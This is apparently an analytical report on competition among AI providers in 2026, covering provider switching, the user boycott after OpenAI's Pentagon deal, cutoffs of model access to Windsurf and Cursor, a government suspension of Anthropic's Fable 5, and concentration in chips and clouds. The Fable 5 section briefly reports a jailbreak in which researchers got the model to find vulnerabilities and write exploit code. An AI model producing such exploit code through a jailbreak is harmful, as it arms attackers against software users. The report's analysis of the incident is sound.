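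*State of AI* (2026) examined usage logs covering 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter and found that no single model dominates and that price alone explains little about which models developers use. Consumers in the American card data, by contrast, were very sensitive to price. The two results are compatible because expensive models are often better. Comparing models by price alone therefore mixes the effects of price and quality, which a demand model tries to separate. *State of AI* predicts that developers will become more sensitive to price as models grow more alike.

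OpenRouter's data do not cover what people do in ChatGPT's own app or what companies buy directly from a developer. Surveys can reach companies that buy directly. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) combines a survey of business leaders with a review of industry developments to assess whether the market would stay competitive. The consulting firm Charles River Associates, which published the article, calls its findings "both encouraging and cautionary" and says that the economics of generative AI differ meaningfully from those of earlier internet platforms, where early leaders often became dominant. The survey predates most of the changes described here, when firms had less experience with any model and less reason to feel tied to one.

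The shortage of computing capacity has also affected business customers. Demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was so strong in the spring of 2026 that the company had frequent outages, which made it a less reliable alternative for firms that wanted to switch to it.

### Leaving over price and leaving over power

These records are good evidence that no AI company can raise its prices or fall behind in quality without losing many paying customers. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if a company misused its power. Most of the customer movement followed new models, lower prices or heavy promotion, and the card data don't show why customers moved.

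The finding that people care little which provider they use means that customers will leave a provider for a slightly better deal. But they might also return to one that had behaved badly if it offered the best model or the lowest price, because they may have no strong objection to it.

Users can even punish a provider for restraint. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, some Claude users disliked the safeguards that limited what it would do, Hindustan Times reports. If customers move to whichever company refuses least, a company loses business by limiting dangerous uses of its model. The freedom to switch providers is supposed to keep AI companies in check, but it could then weaken safeguards that protect people who may not be customers.

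Paying customers are also few. OpenAI has about 50 million subscribers, according to KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), and ChatGPT has more than 1.1 billion monthly users, so fewer than 5% of them pay. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, thinks the number who pay could quadruple but expects paying users to remain a minority.

Consumer subscriptions made up about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026, by estimates that Egan and colleagues cite, so OpenAI would lose about 30% of its revenue if half of its subscribers cancelled. Losing the same number of free users would barely change its revenue at first, though it would lose some data and some of the audience for the advertisements it began showing in 2026. Paying subscribers therefore have most of the power to discipline OpenAI by leaving, but they are a small group, richer and younger than the public,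 and may not be the people an abuse of power would harm.

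## Cases: a user boycott and withdrawals of access

In early 2026, many Americans deleted ChatGPT in protest after OpenAI agreed to supply the US military. The protest offers some evidence on whether people would leave a provider because it had misused its power, which payment records can't show. In other recent cases, a company or a government cut off access to a model, or announced that it would, when people wanted to keep using it.

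### The dispute over military use

Until February 2026, Anthropic was the only leading AI developer approved for use in the American military's classified systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that these could include surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that if Anthropic refused, he would end its contract and label it a national security risk.

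Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He argued that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that crossing the company's limits would go against American values. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. It could also cost Anthropic business with private companies that work for the military.

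Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal worth up to $200 million to put the company's models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement contained the same main limits that Anthropic had demanded, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. Few users could judge whether the limits matched, because that depends on their exact wording and on how the Pentagon interprets the law.

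The government was the first customer to switch providers in this dispute. Its supplier would not accept its terms, and it found another on the same day. If Altman described his agreement correctly, the Pentagon gave up little by accepting OpenAI's limits and still punished the company that had defied it. If he did not, competition among providers helped the Pentagon escape a restriction on its power. A provider that fears losing an army's business has a reason to accept the army's terms.

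Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that chatbots make too many mistakes for use in weapons, and she blamed Anthropic for years of hype about what they could do. If she is right, switching chatbots does not remove the danger, because the alternatives have the same weakness.

### How many people left ChatGPT

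Users spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X, and some posted instructions for deleting an account and moving to Claude. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), a report by the data company Sensor Tower, gives the most detailed figures. American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, from the day before. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store, and on March 2 its US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

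A 295% rise means almost four times as many uninstalls as on the previous day, but the report doesn't give the number of uninstalls, so readers can't tell whether many users left or only a few. Suppose an app has 50 million American users and 0.1% of them delete it on an ordinary day. That is 50,000 people, and a 295% rise adds 147,500 more, or about 0.3% of all users. If only 0.01% delete it on an ordinary day, the same rise adds about 0.03% of all users.

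The report also covers a longer period, from February 28 to March 3, when average daily uninstalls were three times as high as in the previous 30 days. If 0.1% of users normally delete the app each day, four days at triple that rate would mean losing an extra 0.8% of users.

Lee compares the 295% with an average daily change of 9% over the previous month, which makes the jump look even larger. But uninstalls can't have grown steadily by 9% a day, because they would have been 13 times as high after 30 days. Daily changes can have a positive average without any overall growth. For example, if uninstalls go from 100 to 150 and back to 100, the changes are +50% and −33%, which average about +8%.

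Several of the other changes also look smaller in context:

- American downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% on Saturday, but they had risen 14% on Friday, so they were about where they had been on Thursday.
- ChatGPT's daily American users fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. They were only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull.
- Visits to ChatGPT's website were 17% lower on Sunday than on February 23, which was a Monday.

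Claude's gains are harder to explain away, because they came over a weekend. Its daily American users rose 12% on Friday, 5% on Saturday and 8% on Sunday, about 27% in total. In-app subscription revenue rose 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday, so some people were willing to pay for Claude as well as protest. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If the same ratio held for daily users in the United States, Claude's three-day gain equaled less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's users there.

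The number of app deletions is also an imperfect measure of exit. Deleting an app does not cancel a subscription, and someone who deletes it can keep using the website. A person who cancels a subscription but keeps the app is not counted.

Some of Claude's new users would probably have come anyway. It had ranked 124th in the App Store on January 28 and first entered the top ten in mid-February, after Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic had also recently released a feature that imports a user's stored memories, which made moving easier. When the protest began, people therefore already knew of a good alternative and could switch to it with little effort. A boycott of a provider without such a rival would be a harder test of user choice.

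### Whether the change lasted

ChatGPT returned to first place in the App Store later in March, and 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* (2026) called the backlash short-lived. The ranking is weak evidence of this because it mainly reflects current downloads, so an app can regain its place even if none of the users who left come back.

Longer records of use and payment are more informative. Claude had a far larger share of app users in September than in January, but either the boycott or Anthropic's new models could explain the increase. Claude also grew quickly in Britain, whose government had no part in the dispute. British users may have objected to the Pentagon deal too, but the growth there suggests that much of Claude's success had causes other than the boycott.

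To separate the causes, researchers would have to identify people who left during the first days of March, ask them why, and see which provider they were using a year later. Totals for each provider aren't enough, because a protester who returned in April and a programmer who joined Claude in May cancel each other out.

### What the boycott changed

One-star reviews of ChatGPT in the App Store rose 775% on the Saturday, and more than 5,000 were posted on Monday. That day Altman wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He planned to address employees the next day, and promised to work through the difficult issues slowly with the Pentagon, using technical safeguards and other methods. OpenAI's quick response fits the thesis Taylor draws from Hirschman, that complaints carry more weight when the people complaining can leave.

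However, Altman offered safeguards rather than an end to OpenAI's work for the military. The contract's value doesn't explain this choice. If subscribers paid $20 a month, losing 833,000 of them for a year would cost OpenAI $200 million, the most the deal was worth. Those 833,000 are only 1.7% of its 50 million subscribers, so even a modest boycott by paying customers could cost OpenAI more than the contract was worth.

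OpenAI had other reasons to want good relations with the government. The government could become a much larger customer, and it had just shown what it might do to a company that refused. A provider in that position has to weigh the customers it may lose against penalties that no customer can impose.

The boycott did not reduce the government's own power. The Pentagon still had a supplier for its classified network, and the order against Anthropic did not depend on consumer opinion. Most people in other countries whom the military might watch or attack had no OpenAI subscription to cancel.

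The boycott may have helped Anthropic more than it hurt OpenAI. Anthropic had given up a government contract, and thousands of new customers made that refusal less costly. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude's active free users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year and that daily sign-ups had quadrupled. If executives expect the public to reward them for refusing a government, they have more freedom to refuse. Such rewards can restrain a government only if enough suppliers refuse, but they are a more plausible way for consumers to do so than punishing a company that agrees, since the government can always try another supplier.

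Anthropic sued to block the designation, and Amodei called the government's action "retaliatory and punitive". More than 30 people working in the AI industry filed a brief supporting the suit. Unlike users who download a product, a court can order a government to withdraw a designation. The government also faced some of the same switching costs as other customers. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, and the Pentagon declined to say whether it was still using the model in the war with Iran.

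### Anthropic and Windsurf

AI companies also cut off customers. Windsurf is a programming tool that sends its users' requests to AI models, including other companies' models. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was joining a rival, according to Ramzanali and Wheeler's *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026).

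This is an ordinary commercial reason, since few people would expect a carmaker to supply engines to its main competitor. But Anthropic also sells Claude Code, a programming tool that competes with Windsurf. Ramzanali and Wheeler argue that a company in this position can use its control of a model to decide which applications succeed. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier denies or worsens an input that its customers need to compete with it.

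Ramzanali and Wheeler tell this story to support their proposal that the law forbid such withdrawals of access, but their figures do show that many start-ups are exposed to them. Nine in ten start-ups that joined the Y Combinator incubator in summer 2025 built their business around AI from the beginning, and nearly all of those depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### OpenAI and Cursor

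Cursor, another programming tool, became popular partly because it let developers choose among models from competing companies. Many of its users were in effect multihoming without a separate subscription to each provider. In August 2026, SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX, one of Elon Musk's companies, had already absorbed xAI, which makes the Grok models.

Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor. It said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI proposed to end access on November 12, giving the longest notice its contract provided for, and said it would not give Cursor any new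 models before then.

The consulting firm IDC stressed the commercial side in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), saying that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. The timing doesn't show which motive mattered more. OpenAI's contract gave it only a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership, so it had to decide quickly whatever its motive.

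Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor and by then a SpaceX executive, replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). Truell had an interest in making the loss look small. The 5% could mean that every user did a twentieth of their work with OpenAI's models and could easily move it, or that one user in 20 relied on them for everything.

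Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) set out several options for those users. They could switch to Claude or another model inside Cursor, install OpenAI's Codex extension in the same program, or connect their own OpenAI account and pay OpenAI directly for what they used. Connecting their own account would not work with autocomplete, cloud agents, or several other features. Users could still choose among models, but they would pay more or get a less convenient product.

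The cutoff never happened. On November 12, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without saying for how long, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of the month. On December 2, the two companies announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's existing models in the product and added newer ones, including Astra, its most advanced. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, notes that the existing models had stayed available throughout. OpenAI had withheld only its newest technology, for three months.

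Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the new agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Without limits on outputs, SpaceX could train Grok on them. The protections are consistent with OpenAI's original explanation, but neither company has published enough detail to show whether they would prevent another dispute.

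OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX may have wanted to protect the value of its purchase or win OpenAI as a customer for its data centers. If revenue was the reason, developers' demand for the product helped restrain OpenAI. But developers had no part in the negotiations and could not have known in August how the dispute would end, so a company choosing a tool then had to plan for the cutoff.

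Cursor's history also shows a weakness in relying on intermediaries to keep choice open. A service that offers every provider's models makes switching very easy, but only while each provider agrees to supply it and the service's owner is willing to offer them all, and in Cursor's case a single purchase put both conditions in doubt.

### The suspension of Fable 5

A government ordered the fastest withdrawal. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations working on cyber defense. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first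 known American use of export controls of this kind.

The order did not apply to American citizens, but they lost access too. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. A provider that did verify nationality could have kept serving Americans. But those checks would also have let officials cut off chosen groups without inconveniencing everyone else.

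The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company objected that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new frontier model releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a fair and transparent legal process.

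Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran these tests itself and cites them in its own defense, although it says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI center agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

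The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days of suspension. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued work that had begun before the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

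In its accounts, Anthropic does not say how many customers left during the suspension, or whether those who stayed used its older models. Claude Opus 4.8 was still available, so many people probably only had to select a different model. Customers had also had access to Fable 5 for just three days, too little time to build much around it. The disruption would be far more serious for a hospital or bank that had spent a year adapting its systems to one model and then lost access to it in an evening.

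The published accounts contain no evidence that departing customers influenced the government. It had no subscriptions to lose, and the order ended after Anthropic negotiated and changed its product. Switching to another American provider would not have put users beyond the government's reach either, since the Commerce Department could send OpenAI or Google a similar letter. A foreign model such as Kimi offers more independence from Washington but may expose its users to another government's power.

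### Comparing the withdrawals

In all four cases people could find a substitute, but the time they had to move ranged from months to none at all.

| Case | Who acted | Stated reason | Speed | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's government work | US government | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms | Six months to phase out Claude | OpenAI's models | Anthropic sued over its designation |
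| Windsurf | Anthropic | "Odd" to supply a company joining a rival | Before OpenAI had bought it | Other companies' models | Anthropic cut off access |
| Cursor | OpenAI | Doubt that SpaceX would keep to its terms | 76 days' notice, then an extension | Claude and others, or a user's own OpenAI account | OpenAI reversed its decision |
| Fable 5 | US Commerce Department | National security | The same day | Older Claude models and rivals' models | Access returned after 19 days |

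Cursor's users had time to prepare because OpenAI gave the longest notice in its contract. Fable 5's users had no such protection because a government order overrides a provider's promises. Large customers can negotiate long notice periods, which makes the option to leave more useful to them, but those terms bind only the provider that signs the contract.

Four cases can't show how common withdrawals are. Each became news because well-known companies were in open conflict, and the public explanations come mostly from the parties involved. A threat that works is less likely to become public. If a start-up turned down a buyer to avoid losing its supplier, or a provider accepted a government's terms after seeing what happened to Anthropic, the decision might go unreported. The cases do show that suppliers and governments are able and willing to remove a choice that users already have.

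These cases also show that substitutes may be less independent than they look. Claude was one of the main alternatives for developers who expected to lose OpenAI's models in Cursor. But Anthropic, which makes Claude, was reportedly paying SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, $1.25 billion a month for data-center capacity. If Anthropic and SpaceX had a dispute, Claude could be removed from Cursor and also lose some of the computers it runs on.

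## Measurements of ownership: chips, data centres and clouds

Many AI developers rent computers from a competitor, as Anthropic does from SpaceX. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several available models can all depend on the same cloud, chip supplier or distribution platform. His article reviews other people's research and doesn't measure how often this happens. Estimates of who makes, owns and rents AI chips allow a rough test of his argument.

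### Concentration at each layer

Suppose five assistants each have 20% of users. The HHI, which adds up squared market shares, is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If three of the assistants run on one cloud and two on another, the index for clouds is 60² + 40² = 5,200. If both clouds buy all their chips from one maker, the index for chips is 10,000. Users can choose among five assistants, but the chip maker could stop supplying all of them.

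The index measures concentration, which is not quite the same as dependence. If each assistant split its work equally between the two clouds, the cloud index would be 5,000, almost the same as before. But neither cloud could then shut down any assistant by itself, though either could halve their capacity. When every assistant uses only one cloud, the larger cloud can shut down three of them by itself.

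The table gives recent figures for the real supply chain. The HHI column is calculated from the shares and shows a range where some shares are unknown.

| Layer | Date | Largest holders | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 2025 | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | April 2026 | TSMC, nearly 90% | 8,100 |
| AI chips, by computing power shipped | April to June 2026 | Nvidia 62.5%, Google 25.4% | 4,600 |
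| Ownership of AI computing power | End of 2025 | Google about 25%, five companies together 71% | 1,150 to 1,600 |
| Cloud infrastructure in the UK | July 2025 | Amazon and Microsoft, 30% to 40% each | 1,800 to 3,600 |
| Computing power used by the five leading developers | December 2025 | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19% | 2,200 |

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design. International Business Times' *10 Best AI Chip Makers in 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of TSMC's market share but no source for it.

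The chip shares are Epoch AI's estimates, reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. International Business Times gives Nvidia a larger share, 80% to 85% of the market. One possible reason is that Google uses many of its chips itself, so they count towards computing power shipped but generate little sales revenue.

According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022. Both estimates compare chips by their maximum speed, which can differ from their performance in practice.

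Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned that three companies control two-thirds of AI computing power. On Epoch AI's figures, it would take four or five companies to reach that share.

Ownership is the least concentrated layer in the table, but developers can't rent from every owner. Meta has no cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and both Meta and Google use many of their chips to select advertisements and other content. The leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The rest could in principle support more rivals, but its owners already use much of it for other things.

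### Who rents from whom

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The other three leading developers belong to companies that own a lot of hardware.

| Developer | Where its computing power comes from | Competition between developer and supplier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Microsoft sells Copilot |
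| Anthropic | Mainly Amazon and Google, with newer deals with Microsoft and SpaceX | Google sells Gemini, SpaceX sells Grok and Microsoft sells Copilot |
| Google DeepMind | Google, which also rents from SpaceX | SpaceX sells Grok |
| Meta | Its own data centres, plus Google and CoreWeave | Google sells Gemini |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | None, but SpaceX also supplies Anthropic and Google |

All five therefore either rent from a competitor or belong to a company that rents computers to one. Someone who switches from Gemini to Claude to protest against Google still sends Google money, because Anthropic pays for Google's chips. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public tied roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to those chips, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

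Anthropic can't easily leave its suppliers either, so a user who switches to Claude is moving to a company that is itself locked in. An opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, reports from the same filing that Anthropic has $657 billion in infrastructure deals and must pay $498 billion of that, about three-quarters, even if it never uses the capacity. Such contracts normally oblige the supplier to deliver as well, which gives Anthropic some protection.

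Investments add to these ties. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on three partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested in return for shares or part of the revenue, and some had gained rights to be consulted or a degree of control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their partners' clouds, and the cloud companies could see confidential technical and business information. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change clouds and could give the cloud companies information that their competitors lacked. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

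Microsoft has since invested up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), so people who left ChatGPT for Claude were moving between two companies in which Microsoft has a stake. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. OpenAI used to receive only 20% of the revenue from these sales, and since April 2026 it has received none, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. When a business stops buying OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft loses revenue but OpenAI loses none directly. Microsoft may also lose little if the business switches to another developer's model on the same cloud.

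Nvidia is also expanding into the distribution of models. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish open-weight models, for $12.93 billion and had promised to keep it open. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep that promise, since people who download models need chips to run them. But Nvidia could still favour models that run best on its own chips.

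Governments could also become shareholders. In *Antitrust enforcement can deflate the AI bubble before the public pays*, Sharma criticises recent talk of the US government taking a stake in leading AI companies, because a stake would weaken the market's ability to punish bad investments. It would also give the state influence inside companies that people might turn to for protection from the state.

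### How often customers change clouds

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of cloud services in July 2025. It found that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. By contrast, even the lowest estimate for ChatGPT implies that about a third of its subscribers leave within a year.

The CMA identified several obstacles to switching clouds. Clouds differ technically, so a customer that moves may have to rewrite software and retrain staff. Providers charged customers fees to move their data out, though the EU's Data Act is phasing out these fees. Microsoft also charged more for some of its software when customers ran it on a rival's cloud.

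These findings cover cloud customers in general, and the switching rate probably doesn't count companies that add a second cloud without leaving the first. Leading AI developers often do this. OpenAI, for example, relied on Microsoft at first and now also uses Oracle and CoreWeave. It therefore depends less on any one cloud than a typical business does, though it would still need to find a lot of spare capacity if one of these providers withdrew.

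### When a supplier gains by treating a rival badly

A company that depends on a competitor is in danger only if the competitor would gain by harming it. Besanson models when this happens, using a company that sells access to an AI model to application makers and also sells its own application. Without raising the price of access, this company can slow the answers its rivals receive, limit how much text they can send or keep some features for itself. Rivals may find this hard to prove.

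Suppose a programming tool has 1,000 customers and pays its supplier $10 a month for each. The supplier also sells a competing tool, on which it makes $25 a month per customer. If the supplier slows the rival tool and 200 customers switch to its own, it gains $5,000 a month and loses $2,000 in fees, for a net gain of $3,000 a month, assuming the fees are pure profit.

Now suppose the rival can also send requests to another developer's model, and moves the work of 400 of its remaining 800 customers there. The supplier loses another $4,000 in fees and ends up $1,000 worse off. In this example, slowing the rival down loses the supplier money once the rival moves the work of more than 300 customers. The rival needs a second supplier it can turn to quickly, but it doesn't have to leave the first one altogether.

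In Besanson's model, the supplier gives rivals worse access than its own application gets if

α × m × s₀ × (1 − s₀ + s) > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the gain from winning customers. Here α is how much of an application's quality depends on the AI model, m is the supplier's profit margin on its own application, s₀ is that application's market share and s is each rival's share. The right side is the fees lost, which depend on the price of access p, the probability ρ that a rival buys access, how strongly that probability responds to quality (η), and the quality q that rivals receive.

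Multihoming works through η, because rivals with other suppliers leave sooner when quality falls. Besanson notes that many companies now use software that sends each request to one of several AI models, and he expects this to weaken the supplier's incentive to lower quality. His equations include only one supplier, so they don't show how much competition among suppliers would help.

When Besanson adds a second period, the "bargain-then-ripoff" pattern returns, with lower quality in place of higher prices. At first, the supplier treats rivals as well as it treats its own application. Once they have built products around its AI model, it reduces the quality they receive to the lowest level at which they will stay.

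Multihoming, or using several providers, gives little protection if only one supplier has the best model and keeps it from most customers. In April 2026, Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos Preview, which was especially strong at cybersecurity, to about 12 partners, and Besanson estimates that 95% of Anthropic's paying customers had no access. He accepts that restricting a dangerous model can benefit the public. But a company might restrict the same model in the same way to protect its own products.

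Besanson also rates four companies by how much they stand to gain from worsening rivals' access. Google comes first and OpenAI second. Microsoft could favour its own services but had opened Copilot to Anthropic's models. Anthropic has little to gain in the consumer market, which brings in only a small part of its revenue, but more in programming, because of Claude Code.

These ratings are much less reliable than the reasoning behind them. Besanson puts the difference between the quality Google gives itself and the quality it gives rivals at 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1. But with his own inputs for Google and 20 equal rivals, his formula gives at most about 0.05, whatever Google's market share. He describes the ratings as illustrative, and many of the inputs are his own judgements.

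Direct evidence that suppliers give rivals worse access is also missing. As of April 2026, Besanson had found no public sign that Anthropic gave Claude Code better access than its rivals, and he proposes testing for it by comparing speed, features and the amount of text each tool can handle. Windsurf's experience shows that a supplier may cut off a customer openly. Ramzanali and Wheeler's proposed law would also bar unjust discrimination in price, speed and quality, and enforcing it would require the same kind of measurements.

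This reasoning also helps explain why the most concentrated layers may not be the most dangerous commercially. ASML and TSMC don't sell AI assistants, so harming a developer would lose them a customer without helping a product of their own. Google supplies Anthropic with chips and computing power but also competes with Claude, so it has more to gain from harming Anthropic.

A government can restrict the supply of chips without a commercial motive. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia and AMD have designed weaker versions to comply. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Export controls are probably not the only cause. But a government with authority over one maker of essential machines or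 chips can affect many AI providers at once, however much they compete for users.

### Challengers to the largest suppliers

Nvidia's customers have alternatives. About three-quarters of Google's computing power comes from chips it designs, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Amazon designs a chip called Trainium, and Anthropic uses four kinds of chips, including Google's and Amazon's. In October 2026, OpenAI, which has mostly used Nvidia's chips, said it planned to buy TPUs. That same week, Parekh reports, Oracle became the first major cloud company other than Google to offer them.

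AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in selling graphics processors, nearly doubled its data-centre revenue in a year, to $8.5 billion in the three months to September 2026. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was still more than ten times as large, at $89 billion in the three months to July. Some customers became more willing to consider other suppliers after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in late 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Rival Chipmakers Reportedly Chip Away At Nvidia Customers Since Jensen Huang’s Exit*. But industry executives still saw TPUs as a second option rather than a full replacement for Nvidia's chips.

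Research papers show a similarly slow change in which chips are used. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found that mentions of AMD chips rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026 and mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213, but Nvidia remained the usual choice. Mentions of TPUs fell by 7% even as Google was winning large customers, so papers are a poor guide to what commercial data centres buy.

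These alternatives make developers less dependent on Nvidia, but some of them share a supplier with it. Hindustan Times reports that TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies its rivals. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's may also be buying from a more direct competitor. Huawei depends less on TSMC because export controls have pushed it towards Chinese factories, but its chips have the same political drawback as Chinese models.

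Suppliers also have reasons to want many customers. Nvidia's four or five largest buyers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI, and some of them design competing chips. Selling to smaller cloud companies makes Nvidia less dependent on these buyers. In the quarter to July 2026, the largest cloud and internet companies bought $48.7 billion of its data-centre products and everyone else bought $40.3 billion, according to *Nvidia fiscal Q2 answer to losing market share* (2026), by the investment site I/O Fund. The site projects that the second group will be buying more than the first within a year.

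This interest in a broad market helps explain how companies such as CoreWeave could grow quickly without making chips or running a popular assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered owning more of their computing power. These developments could make AI providers more independent of one another in a few years, as long as the smaller suppliers survive.

### What a bust could do

Smaller AI providers might not survive a financial crash. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those in railway history could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the American railway crash of 1873, stronger companies took over many that had failed.

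Some new cloud companies already look vulnerable. Common Dreams cites an estimate by the economist Dean Baker that CoreWeave pays 16% interest on its long-term debt. If AI developers rented less computing power, companies with large debts would run out of money before those with other profitable businesses. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could then buy data centres and chips cheaply. They might also gain influence over a struggling AI developer, because they are among the suppliers it would owe.

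A bust would strain the large companies too. Common Dreams reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $9.1 billion more cash than it took in during the third quarter of 2026. Wheeler's outcome therefore depends on how much cash the largest firms have left when their rivals fail, and on whether competition authorities let them buy those rivals.

Some economists worry less about such takeovers. AEI's *In AI, bigger firms mean faster progress* argues that technology mergers often coincide with more research, and that inventions often spread more widely after a large company acquires them. But AT&T invented an answering machine and held it back for fear of harming its main business, as Corrigan (2025) notes in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*. After a 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T license its patents freely, follow-on inventions outside telecommunications rose by 15%. Even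 if AEI is right about research, a takeover leaves developers with one fewer independent supplier.

Earlier busts sometimes helped newcomers by leaving useful equipment behind, such as the fibre-optic cables laid during the internet boom of the late 1990s. AI chips left after a bust would probably be less valuable, because newer chips make them obsolete within years. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could help newcomers instead, since anyone with a copy could keep building on them after their developer had failed.

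## Tests of the alternatives: open-weight models and decentralised networks

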